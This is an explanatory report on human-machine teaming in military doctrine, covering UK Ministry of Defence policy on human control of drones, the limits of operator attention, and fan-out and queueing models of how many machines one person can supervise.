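# Human-machine teaming in military doctrine: human attention and the oversight of many autonomous systems

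## What is human-machine teaming, and why does the number of machines per person matter?

Human-machine teaming divides work between people and automated systems so that each does the tasks it does better, under human direction. In armed forces the machines are mostly drones, but they also include ground robots, uncrewed boats and software that plans routes or sorts sensor data. Computers are good at searching large amounts of data and repeating precise actions without tiring. People are generally better at interpreting ambiguous scenes, for example when judging whether a figure holding a gun is a fighter or a child who has picked one up.

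The machine-to-operator ratio, the number of machines that one person directs or supervises at once, strongly affects how a human-machine team works. Armed forces want to raise this ratio because they can buy drones faster than they can find and train people to fly them. Human attention does not grow with the ratio, which raises the question of how well one person can oversee many machines, especially armed ones.

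### The main terms

Specialists disagree on what counts as a human-machine team. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on the use of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2035, describes such teams as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argue that this description is too broad. Their example is a drone operator whose image-recognition software picks out a target for artillery to destroy. A person, an AI system and a robot all take part, but the machine is still a tool. They reserve the word "team" for a relationship in which both sides share an understanding of the situation, communicate in both directions and reassign tasks as they go. In 2024 they judged that the technology did not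 yet allow all of this.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, use a less demanding definition, which requires only a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both human and machine. For example, an operator's rules of engagement limit what a drone does, and the drone's classification of targets changes what the operator does next. An artillery piece does not qualify because it produces no behaviour or information of its own for the crew to take into account. This broad definition is good enough for questions of oversight, because a person can lose track of twenty machines just as easily whether they are tools or teammates.

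An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it acts partly on its own. "Drone" usually means an uncrewed aircraft. These aircraft still need staff. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) lists a pilot who controls the flight and a sensor operator who runs the cameras among the standard roles, though on many smaller aircraft one person does both jobs.

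In this report, an autonomous machine is one that carries out some of its tasks without a person's step-by-step control. The UK Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in a 2018 concept note, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and called a system that follows predefined rules merely automated. Under that definition, a weapon could choose its own route and target and still not count as autonomous. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing from a group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed signs that the ministry was becoming more flexible. The ministry's note concedes that no agreed boundary exists, and that in the loose technical sense even a landmine can qualify as autonomous, since it reacts to an outside stimulus with no one watching it.

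In one-to-many control, one operator sets goals and limits for several machines while software handles the routine work. Ukrainian units already deliver cargo this way. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click in a single interface and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

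A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves and that an operator can direct as one unit. LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, defines a swarm by whether the drones cooperate, not by how many there are. The ministry's account doesn't describe the cargo drones cooperating in flight, so theirs is one-to-many control. The American company Shield AI is trying to create a swarm with LUCAS, a US one-way attack drone. TWZ (2026), a defence news site, reported that the company's software would let groups of these drones manoeuvre together and adapt to changing conditions, and that a demonstration with a single operator was due in autumn 2026. Many products sold as swarms offer only one-to-many control.

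### Three positions for the person

The person responsible for a machine usually has one of three roles. Someone "in the loop" approves each action, so the machine finds a target or proposes a route and then waits. Someone "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it. Someone in the third role, which many people call "out of the loop", sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a period or a type of target, and the machine then acts within them without further approval.

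The UK Ministry of Defence gives an example of this last kind of order, in which a machine goes to a map square, surveys a specified area and reports enemy units. It otherwise sends only a report on its own condition every three days.

In practice, the three arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A machine that needs approval does not act. A supervised machine goes ahead, so a distracted supervisor has in effect consented. A machine working within preset limits also goes ahead, and the person may learn of it only afterwards. Requiring approval protects most against inattention, but a person must decide on every action. Preset limits require the least attention during the mission, but someone must foresee before launch what the machine might meet.

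Real missions mix these positions. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported in August 2026 that a pilot in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber drone unit, can have several aircraft flying preplanned routes and connect to each for only a few minutes to line up its strike. Each aircraft operates within preset limits on the way to the target and under direct human control at the moment of attack. A statement that a drone "has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the action.

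### Four steps of oversight

Oversight means a person's real ability to notice what a machine is doing, understand it, decide whether to intervene, and change or stop it in time. A failure at any of these four steps makes the others ineffective.

Suppose that one operator supervises four drones patrolling a road near a border they must not cross. The operator looks at each video feed for ten seconds in turn. Just after the operator looks away from one drone, jamming upsets its navigation and it begins to drift towards the border, 1,200 metres away, at 20 metres per second. It will cross in 60 seconds. (The figures are invented, but the steps are not.)

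- **Noticing.** The operator has three other feeds to check and returns to this one after 30 seconds.
- **Understanding.** The picture shows a drone off its route. It could be avoiding an obstacle, following something or malfunctioning. Checking the map and the navigation data takes 15 seconds.
- **Deciding.** The operator weighs turning the drone back against landing it, which takes 5 seconds.
- **Intervening.** Sending the command and turning the aircraft takes another 5 seconds.

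The total is 55 seconds, and the drone turns back with 5 seconds to spare. With eight drones and the same routine, the operator would return to the feed after 70 seconds, when the drone had already crossed. The operator would be just as skilled and the controls would work just as well, but the operator would reach the stop button too late to prevent the crossing.

This example is also an easy case, because only one drone needs help. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that one person can keep watching four video feeds from drones that circle areas of interest. But flying a single drone through complex terrain while avoiding threats takes a person's full attention, leaving the other machines unwatched. In the patrol example, an operator who had to steer one drone by hand for two minutes would miss the drift. The operator's workload therefore depends at least as much on what each machine demands,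 and whether those demands coincide, as on the number of machines.

The person's position changes which step is hardest. When a machine stops and requests approval, the operator is alerted and only has to understand the request and decide. A supervisor has to do all four steps while the machine keeps moving. When a machine operates within preset limits, people have to do much of the understanding and deciding before launch, and the operator has very little to notice if the machine sends nothing for three days.

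### The manpower case for higher ratios

The war in Ukraine shows how a shortage of people limits the use of machines. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that by 2025 Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year, small aircraft that a pilot flies through video goggles. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average that year, up from about 10,000 a month in 2024. Soldiers are harder to find, and Ukraine, outnumbered by Russia, increasingly uses machines to hold its front line, as Livingstone (2026) reported for Defense News in *'We don't have infantry'*. One pilot can fly many drones one after another, so Ukraine does not need a pilot for every drone it uses in a month, but the number of pilots limits how many drones can be in the air at once.

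In *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, Richard Drake argues for moving away from one-to-one control of drones. Drake writes that most of the cheap drones in Ukraine need one operator each, far fewer than older remotely piloted aircraft, which can require up to 150 to 200 people apiece. Training an operator takes three to four weeks, which is manageable for a small fleet but not for thousands of machines, particularly when frequent software and tactical updates require further training. Each additional drone under one-to-one control also adds a video feed and a set of decisions to coordinate.

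Assigning several drones to each operator reduces the number of people a force must train. Keeping 1,000 drones in the air at one operator each takes 1,000 trained people and, by Drake's figures, 3,000 to 4,000 weeks of instruction. At five drones per operator, the same force needs 200 people and 600 to 800 weeks, assuming the course stays the same length. Under the model in Drake's RUSI commentary, the operator sets objectives and constraints, authorises attacks and redirects the group as the situation changes, rather than flying any aircraft minute by minute. Software navigates, keeps the drones apart and flags when a person needs to step in. Drake adds that having fewer operators near the front leaves fewer people and radio signals for an enemy to find, and that one small team can combine drones that search, confirm, jam and strike in a single mission.

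Drake has a commercial interest in this conclusion, having led the defence technology company Anduril UK since 2023, according to his RUSI author page, *Dr Richard Drake*. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, describes the company's goal as perfecting one-to-many autonomy, with its Lattice software as the key. But the shortage Drake describes is real, and others had pointed to it earlier. Norton warned in 2016 that American staffing practices would become unsustainable as uncrewed aircraft grew in number and capability. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US congressional watchdog GAO, found that the Air Force had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets for these aircraft.

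The figure of 150 to 200 people closely matches American numbers for a continuous patrol, which keeps an aircraft overhead around the clock, rather than for a single aircraft. Each such patrol by Predator or Reaper drones took several aircraft and roughly 180 airmen, according to a US Air Force release reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of those people did not fly the aircraft. Air Force Reserve Command lists maintainers, intelligence personnel and weather forecasters alongside the pilots and sensor operators. For the larger Global Hawk, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 260 people per patrol, some 160 of them imagery analysts. Letting one pilot supervise five aircraft would reduce the number of pilots needed, but it would not by itself reduce the work of maintaining aircraft or interpreting images. If the five aircraft collect five times as much video,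 they may need more analysts.

Needing fewer operators may not make the force smaller. Kaushal and colleagues note that repair and supply work can grow with the number of machines. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade quoted by Euromaidan Press, says that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* found that an earlier generation of drones, remotely piloted aircraft, had lower personnel costs per flying hour than crewed surveillance aircraft, but commanders wanted so many more hours that overall personnel numbers did not fall.

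An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) also objects to autonomy on cost. It argues that each added layer makes a drone more expensive, until commanders hesitate to lose it, and that money spent on training pilots goes further. Prices in Ukraine give this some support. According to figures relayed by Euromaidan Press, Andrii Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering sells autonomy modules, put the price of an AI drone that hunts and strikes as part of a swarm at $2,000 to $3,000. A night drone with a pilot and automatic target lock costs about $700. The company responds that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in hard missions. *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) observes that people still conduct most drone operations and that this is changing only gradually.

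### Less attention per machine

One-to-many control is meant to reduce the human attention spent on each machine, but oversight consists of that attention. An operator with an hour can give one drone all sixty minutes, five drones twelve minutes each, or twenty drones three minutes each.

The two aims do not always conflict. Much of a pilot's effort goes into work that takes little judgement, such as holding a course. The bombers of Lasar's Group may fly for more than 25 minutes each way, and a pilot who does not have to fly the transit and can concentrate on the strike may oversee the attack as well as before. But this works only if two aircraft do not need judgement at once and the operator knows in advance when it will be needed, because nobody is watching an aircraft that goes wrong in transit.

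To deal with this, software in Drake's model flags the moments that need a person, so the machine does much of the noticing, which is the first step of oversight. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise calls for automated alerts that leave a person enough time to take in the situation, decide and act. Designing these alerts involves a trade-off between early warning and false alarms. In the border patrol, an alert set to sound at the border would come too late. One set to sound at any departure from the route would come in time, but it would also sound whenever a gust pushed a drone off course, and each false alarm would draw the operator's attention away from the other drones.

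## What do UK doctrine and policy say about human attention and control?

The UK Ministry of Defence discussed alerts as part of a wider argument in Joint Concept Note 1/18, its May 2018 paper on human-machine teaming. The ministry expected uncrewed machines to give British forces numbers they could not otherwise muster. It also expected the people directing those machines to run short of attention, and doubted that automation alone would solve this. Later policy required human control but left each project to determine how much attention that control takes and how many machines one person may direct.

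A joint concept note explores how the armed forces might fight in future, whereas doctrine guides how they operate now and policy directives bind staff. The ministry wrote this note to guide the design of future forces and help frame policy on automation, so commanders are not required to follow its warnings. The ministry limited the note to "narrow" AI, meaning software for specific tasks, and warned that its assumptions would not hold if machines approached the general abilities of the human brain.

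### Automation and the span of command

A span of command is the number of subordinates, units or machines that one commander can direct effectively. The UK Ministry of Defence calls it simplistic to assume that automation will "effortlessly increase spans of command", even though software can fly, navigate and sort data. Automated machines cope badly with situations their designers did not foresee. Near its limits, a machine tends either to fail outright, without the gradual decline that would warn an observer, or to detect that it cannot continue and hand the problem to a person, often at the most stressful moment. That person may not have been following events and may have no time to catch up. Airlines still need pilots for the few occasions when the autopilot cannot cope.

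Those pilots have one aircraft to save. Other things being equal, an operator with twelve drones would receive such calls twelve times as often as an operator with one. Jamming or bad weather could also make several drones reach their limits at once.

Human attention is also a difficulty, because it is neither constant nor consistent. The ministry says that people struggle to stay attentive while monitoring a system, that their skills fade without practice, and that someone who has been idle struggles to become alert and grasp the essentials in time. The note quotes Major General Michael Vane's description of the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". It also cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as a textbook case of faded skill and a misunderstood situation.

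The ministry's first remedy is to redesign the operator's job around searching for a defined object or exploring a scene for anything odd, because people stay more engaged in those tasks. The second is software that monitors the operator's workload and takes over some tasks when the load grows too heavy. This could prevent a collapse in the operator's performance, but it would also move decisions to the machine when the operator is least able to judge whether it should make them.

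The note's position on fast combat is less settled. It predicts that machines will make many tactical decisions themselves, especially against an enemy with similar machines, wherever this is lawful and the commander judges the advantage worth the risk. It still calls for people to oversee the fight, because machines reacting to one another may produce unintended effects and events may go beyond what the machines can handle. Both are rare surprises in a fast-moving scene, and the note has already said that people are bad at watching for rare surprises.

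### Fewer people among more machines

The UK Ministry of Defence expects a high ratio of AI-driven systems to people, and therefore "proportionally fewer points of human consciousness within the system". For example, a convoy of ten lorries with two soldiers in each has twenty people who might notice a child near the verge or a village that has emptied since morning. If the lorries are uncrewed and share one operator, only that person can notice such things, through whichever camera is on the screen.

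Machines do not need encouragement or discipline, which removes some of the work of command, but the ministry argues that mental load still limits how many active elements one person can control. An operator flying simple drones, or dealing with complicated ones that go wrong, may have no capacity left to think about the mission. The note cites a 2016 British trial with four or five systems, and a claim that one person can control 80 or more drones if they appear as a single entity.

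The ministry's main answer is to vary the level of control during a mission. An operator could "park" some machines on low-risk tasks that suit automation, such as circling an empty field, while attending to the one that has found something ambiguous. Automated alerts would be the safeguard for the parked machines.

This safeguard works only if the machine can detect that something is wrong. Elsewhere in the note, the ministry shows how an opponent can prevent that. Image-recognition software labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After changes to the pixels too slight for a person to see, it labelled the same photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. If a drone misidentified a vehicle in this way, its confidence would rise, so nothing would trigger an alert. The operator would have to find the mistake by checking on the drone, which parking it was meant to make unnecessary.

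The ministry also proposes a pool of uncrewed systems that many operators can share. Whoever best understands a situation could take control of the most suitable machine and release those no longer needed. Preset permissions would limit what each person could do. For example, someone on watch in an operations room might briefly aim a drone's camera to show its pilot a target, but could not fly the aircraft. An "asset owner" would keep track of who had borrowed each machine. The number of machines per person could change from minute to minute, which makes it harder to set a fixed limit. There is also a risk during each handover that each person will believe the other is watching the machine.

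### Reliability, trust and workload

In paragraph 4.18 of the note, the UK Ministry of Defence concludes that reliability and trust can determine how many machines a person can effectively run, citing a 2003 workload analysis by Dixon and Wickens. It says that as the number of machines per operator rises, trust in the whole system falls quickly if the automation or the controls become less reliable, and distrust adds to the operator's workload.

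An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose each drone has a 5% chance of developing a fault in an hour. An operator with two drones has a fault to deal with about once every ten hours, and an operator with twenty has one about every hour. If the fault rate doubles, the first operator has a fault every five hours and barely notices. The second has two an hour and may start checking the other drones by hand in case they are next, which takes up the attention that automation had freed.

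A force may buy cheap drones to have many of them, but if they are less reliable, it may need more operators for the same number of aircraft. The ministry also warns against automating whatever is easy and leaving people to do the rest, which it expects to produce systems that are cheap but neither resilient nor effective.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise such a weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry rejects a general requirement for real-time supervision, arguing that it could restrict performance unnecessarily. It says, for example, that a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that detect threats and open fire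 faster than a person can react.

Boardman and McNeish explain the phrase in more detail in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Both work for the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but they stress that their paper does not represent ministry policy. They use a NATO research group's working description, which says that people have control if they can make informed choices in enough time to influence a system, either to produce an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. NATO research also identifies six dimensions of control, and a person can have more or less of each. The right-hand column of the table below applies these dimensions to a rising number of machines per operator.

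| Dimension of control | Likely effect of more machines per person |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among the possible courses of action | A hurried operator may only accept or reject what the software proposes |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Orders to a whole group replace adjustments to single machines |
| Time to decide and act | Each machine gets a smaller share of the operator's time |
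| Understanding of the situation | The operator has more places and events to follow |
| Understanding of the system | The operator has more faults, modes and fuel levels to keep in mind |
| Ability to predict what the system will do | Machines may react to one another as well as to their surroundings |

Good design can offset some of these effects. A display that summarises twenty drones well may inform an operator better than four raw video feeds. The shortage of time is harder to offset, because the operator has the same amount of time however many drones there are.

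Boardman and McNeish write that real-time supervision may not be feasible if an enemy cuts communications, a weapon has to respond too quickly, the information is too complex, or there are more systems than people can supervise. They write that control set in advance may then be the only feasible option. A ship's crew cannot slow down a hypersonic missile, but the force that deploys drones partly decides how many each operator supervises, because it could assign more operators or launch fewer drones. The ministry's example of ship defence therefore gives little support to setting limits in advance merely because the operator has too many machines to watch.

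Control in advance also demands more from mission planners, who have to set the machines' limits and the conditions for breaking off. Boardman and McNeish argue that this counts as meaningful control only if someone has considered the moral, ethical and legal contingencies beforehand. If an operator sends twenty armed drones to patrol a valley for two hours, somebody must have asked before launch what the drones would do if refugees entered it. Designers, testers, trainers and legal reviewers share the work, as do the people who examine afterwards what went wrong.

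The paper's draft system requirements are still far from a finished standard. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with a measurable figure. For the border patrol described earlier, the figure would be at most 60 seconds, and the arrangement with eight drones would fail the requirement. Boardman and McNeish leave the figure open because it depends on the system and its use.

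In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on responsible AI, context-appropriate involvement centres on the human as "the accountable actor". The report bases the need for people to intervene on the legal obligations of each person's role, whereas Boardman and McNeish ask first whether a person can influence the machine. A commander may be answerable for a group of drones without having had time to stop any of them. Boardman and McNeish call this danger "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy policy and have little real influence. The 2022 policy offers some protection, because it tells people not to accept formal responsibility unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks.

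### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. The directive is based on meaningful human control, which people exercise through involvement appropriate to the context. It does not list acceptable systems, because the ministry believes compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is.

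The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

The chapter on teams of people and AI contains the rules closest to the problem of attention. Every project must design its system around its users, and military projects must also follow the ministry's established process for human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. According to a footnote, this older process does not specifically address AI. Projects must identify their users and those users' needs, and write human-factors requirements with criteria for judging whether the system meets them. They must also involve users in development and testing, including tests of software updates and retrained AI.

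Projects must also analyse how they divide work between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy, and show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. This is demanding when one operator controls many systems, because the division of work may change several times in a mission. For example, a project team would have to examine what happens when an operator puts five drones on hold to concentrate on a sixth, as well as the calmer periods before and after.

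JSP 936 has no specific rule on workload. A project could cover workload in its human-factors requirements, for example by specifying how quickly an operator must notice a drone off its route, but the directive does not require this. It also does not require anyone to measure how performance changes as the number of machines rises. It recommends that projects consider the numbers and locations of the staff they will need, but a project could do that without considering how much one person can watch.

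Under the directive, the ministry must train and supervise staff until they are competent. The directive also calls it "essential" that users practise a wide variety of scenarios, including rare cases that put the team under stress and force it back to older ways of working. The status of this instruction is unclear because the directive sorts its instructions into "must" and "should". The analysis of training needs should cover how users learn to trust the system to the right degree, which matters because the 2018 note describes a loop between distrust and workload.

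The chapter on verification is stricter, but it is about the AI. Projects must show that the AI works throughout its "operational design domain", the range of conditions its developers intend it for, including the edges. They must also show that it behaves safely when it encounters something outside that range. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. A drone's navigation software could pass all these tests even if its operator had too many drones to supervise.

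Two other provisions could close part of this gap. When the context in which people use a system changes, the UK Ministry of Defence requires a review of how they control it. Moving from four drones per operator to twelve looks like such a change, though the directive does not name the ratio as an example. The ministry also recommends that an expert make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. Those checks would help, but they take time that one-to-many control is supposed to save.

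Neither the 2022 policy nor JSP 936 sets a maximum number of machines per person or a measurable minimum standard for oversight. The ministry relies instead on the judgement of senior people. It singles out AI in weapons for special attention, and projects with the most serious ethical risk ratings need approval from its second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. They can refuse an arrangement that gives one person too much to watch, but they have no common threshold for deciding how much is too much.

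The UK Ministry of Defence has been slow to put the directive into practice. In October 2025 it described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" and said it was still turning high-level policy into guidance for specific uses. The officers in charge of the work said their most significant challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The ministry wants more machines per person because personnel are scarce, but it also has too few specialists to check that arrangement.

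### The push for larger numbers

Meanwhile, the government set out to field many more uncrewed machines. Under the "20-40-40" mix in the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, 20% of the Army's equipment would be crewed platforms such as armoured vehicles, 40% would be reusable uncrewed machines such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40% would be consumables such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones.

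This mix points towards a force in which crewed platforms are the smallest part and the people in them direct much of the rest, but it does not give a ratio of machines to operators. If the shares counted individual platforms, there would be two reusable machines for every crewed vehicle, but a vehicle may carry several people and only some of them might be free to supervise drones. Consumables make the ratio even harder to work out, because nobody supervises a shell after firing it, while a one-way drone may circle for some time before it attacks.

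In June 2026 the UK defence secretary and the heads of the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in a letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). One of the taskforce's four aims is to use swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems to achieve greater "scale and agility". The others concern intelligence, the electromagnetic environment and planning. They asked staff to be bold and to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. They also called for responsible and ethical use, but did not discuss how many machines a person can oversee.

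The letter also says that AI models have gone from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence" within a few years. If so, the 2018 note's assumption of narrow AI is becoming outdated, and some of its warnings about machines that fail at the edge of their design may be too. Its claims about people are less affected, because a more capable drone may need help less often, but the person helping it has no more attention than in 2018.

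The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allots over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, out of a total of £298 billion, and states that "cheap, massed, precise systems now dominate". The £5 billion figure is a poor guide to how many machines each person will direct, because some of it pays for machines that could each have several people assigned to them. At least £1.3 billion goes to a naval fleet that mixes crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.1 billion to autonomous mine hunting. Another £220 million is for up to 24 armed drones that will operate alongside helicopters such as the Apache.

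Smaller sums are more likely to raise the ratio. The plan sets aside £400 million for inexpensive, expendable autonomous systems and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces, and another £50 million for devices that aircraft can launch, such as swarms of small drones. The taskforce has £100 million for all four of its aims and works in sprints of six to nine months. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and measures success by "operational advantage delivered", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. JSP 936 applies to its work from the outset, including the rules on testing with users, but a sprint leaves little time to learn how people supervise a new system during uneventful shifts after months in service.

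The rules are due to change too. The June letter promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI and further work on the ministry's legal and ethical framework. The investment plan also promised the new approach, and added that the ministry would set out clear policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use. JSP 936 commits the ministry to reviewing the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. *Supporting Resources*, a web page of material on military AI ethics, lists a second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

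### Flexible rules and their critics

The ministry defends flexible rules partly by arguing that systems differ. A single ratio for mine-hunting boats, surveillance drones and armed aircraft would be too strict for some and too loose for others. The missile-defence example supports a similar argument against requiring live supervision in every case.

The ministry also fears that rules will go out of date or cover technology they were not meant to cover. The 2018 note gives the example of a Nevada law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decisions. Crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes routinely do this, so the law heavily restricted sales of ordinary commercial vehicles, and the state soon repealed it. The ministry adds that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than less automated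 ones, in which case a state might find it hard to justify not using them.

The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* warns that some adversaries may use AI in malign, unsafe and unethical ways, and says that Britain is working with allies on norms and standards for military AI. The 2022 policy also favours building norms of use over seeking agreed technical definitions, which it says is likely to be difficult.

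Critics reply that such flexibility can leave the government free to do almost anything. Article 36 made this case in 2018 about the ministry's old definition of an autonomous system, which required the system to understand higher-level intent. The group argued that no foreseeable weapon could do this, so a promise not to develop autonomous weapons sounded progressive but placed no limit on the weapons Britain could build. A House of Lords committee on AI had already asked the government to align its definition with the rest of the world's, and the government had refused. Article 36 wanted the government to state which elements of human control must be present in an attack and to support negotiations on a treaty at the United Nations, rather than quickly replace the definition.

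A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published its report *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee called for an operational definition of autonomous weapons and for human control at every stage of a system's life.

The ministry has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. JSP 936 describes an autonomous system as one that can act on high-level goals set by human operators and choose among courses of action. It no longer requires the machine to understand anyone's intent, so machines that forces can build today may qualify. The directive also adopts the term "meaningful human control", which Boardman and McNeish say Article 36 popularised. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, was a member of the ministry's AI ethics panel in 2022, although the panel had no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

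The critics still lack a statement of how much control is enough. The ministry's case for flexibility is an argument against a single limit for all systems, but it does not rule out setting a separate limit for each one. JSP 936 already calls for projects to define the conditions in which their AI may operate, and the number of machines per operator could be one of them. A project might state, for instance, that one person may supervise up to six armed drones with no more than two attacks awaiting approval. Adding a seventh drone would then clearly change the context of use, and the team would have to re-examine how its operators exert control. If the project states no number, a unit could go from six drones to twelve without the paperwork showing any change.

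## How is the number of machines one person can supervise calculated?

The usual starting point for setting a maximum number of drones per operator is fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one person can run. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah developed it in the early 2000s. The calculation uses how long a machine can work without help and how long a person takes to deal with it when it needs help. The result is an upper limit and can be several times the number of machines that the same person could check for mistakes.

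### Deriving fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. It defines interaction time as the expected time the person must then spend on the robot to bring it back to peak performance.

Suppose that one operator supervises a fleet of identical surveillance drones. Each drone can fly for 10 minutes on its own and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, perhaps to receive a new search area. (These figures are illustrative, as are the results calculated from them.) While one drone flies alone for 10 minutes, the operator can fit in twenty 30-second interactions with other drones. Adding the original drone gives 21. In general:

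fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

With times in seconds, this is (600 + 30) / 30 = 21.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives the same formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Each drone in the example takes 30 seconds out of every 630, or 4.8% of the operator's time, so 21 drones fill it. A drone flown by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so it takes all of the operator's time and the fan-out is 1.

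Fan-out also depends on the threshold. If the drones' owner tolerates less drift from the planned route, so that each drone needs help after 5 minutes, fan-out falls from 21 to 11, even though the drones and the operator are the same.

The formula covers identical machines that work independently. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A drone that can fly alone for only 2 minutes could share an operator with four of the drones in the example, because four interactions take the full 2 minutes. An operator who returned to the demanding drone several times in each round could supervise more drones, but would have to plan everything else around it.

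### Measuring the two times

One way to measure neglect time is to put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found that this consistently overestimated neglect time. Their videotapes showed people redirecting robots early because they could see a dead end ahead. People also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to "activity time", which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They calculated fan-out by dividing activity time by interaction time.

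Interaction time is harder to measure, because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into a command. Only the last step can be seen clearly in keystrokes or mouse clicks.

Crandall and colleagues measured how far a robot's performance fell while its operator was busy with other work, and how quickly it recovered once the operator returned. Forty students steered simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the software blocked access to it for a set time, during which the student steered a second robot or did arithmetic. After 30 seconds alone, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. A robot that needed an instruction at each junction had almost stopped making progress.

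Olsen and Wood instead worked backwards from fan-out. They gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and took the average number in motion as the fan-out. They then divided activity time by that number to estimate interaction effort. Some early participants collected their pay without really trying, so the researchers organised races with cash prizes, and fan-out rose. An operator six hours into an uneventful night shift may make an effort closer to that of the early participants than that of the racers.

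### From a timetable to a queue

An operator could run 21 drones only if their requests for help came in turn, on a schedule, but real requests bunch together. Suppose each drone's requests arrive at random, on average once every 10 minutes, and each takes a random amount of time, on average 30 seconds. The operator handles them one at a time in order of arrival. This is the simplest standard model in queueing theory, known as M/M/1.

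Let *N* be the number of drones, *s* the average time per request (0.5 minutes) and *a* the average gap between requests from one drone (10 minutes). Then:

- share of time the operator is busy: *ρ* = *N* × *s* / *a*
- mean wait before the operator starts on a request: *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)
- chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes: *ρ* × e^(−(1 − *ρ*) × *t* / *s*)

For 16 drones, *ρ* is 16 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.8, and the mean wait is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 2 minutes.

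| Drones | Operator busy | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds | 18% |
| 16 | 80% | 2 minutes | 54% |
| 19 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 86% |

Going from 10 drones to 16 quadruples the mean wait, and adding three more multiplies it by almost five. At 20 drones, requests arrive as fast as the operator can clear them and the queue has no stable length. The limit is 20 here rather than 21 because the 10 minutes run from one request to the next, whereas neglect time starts when the operator finishes with a drone. Delay climbs this steeply because an operator cannot use quiet minutes to handle requests that have not yet arrived. The operator must clear any backlog from a busy period in later spare time, and one who is busy 95% of the time has very little.

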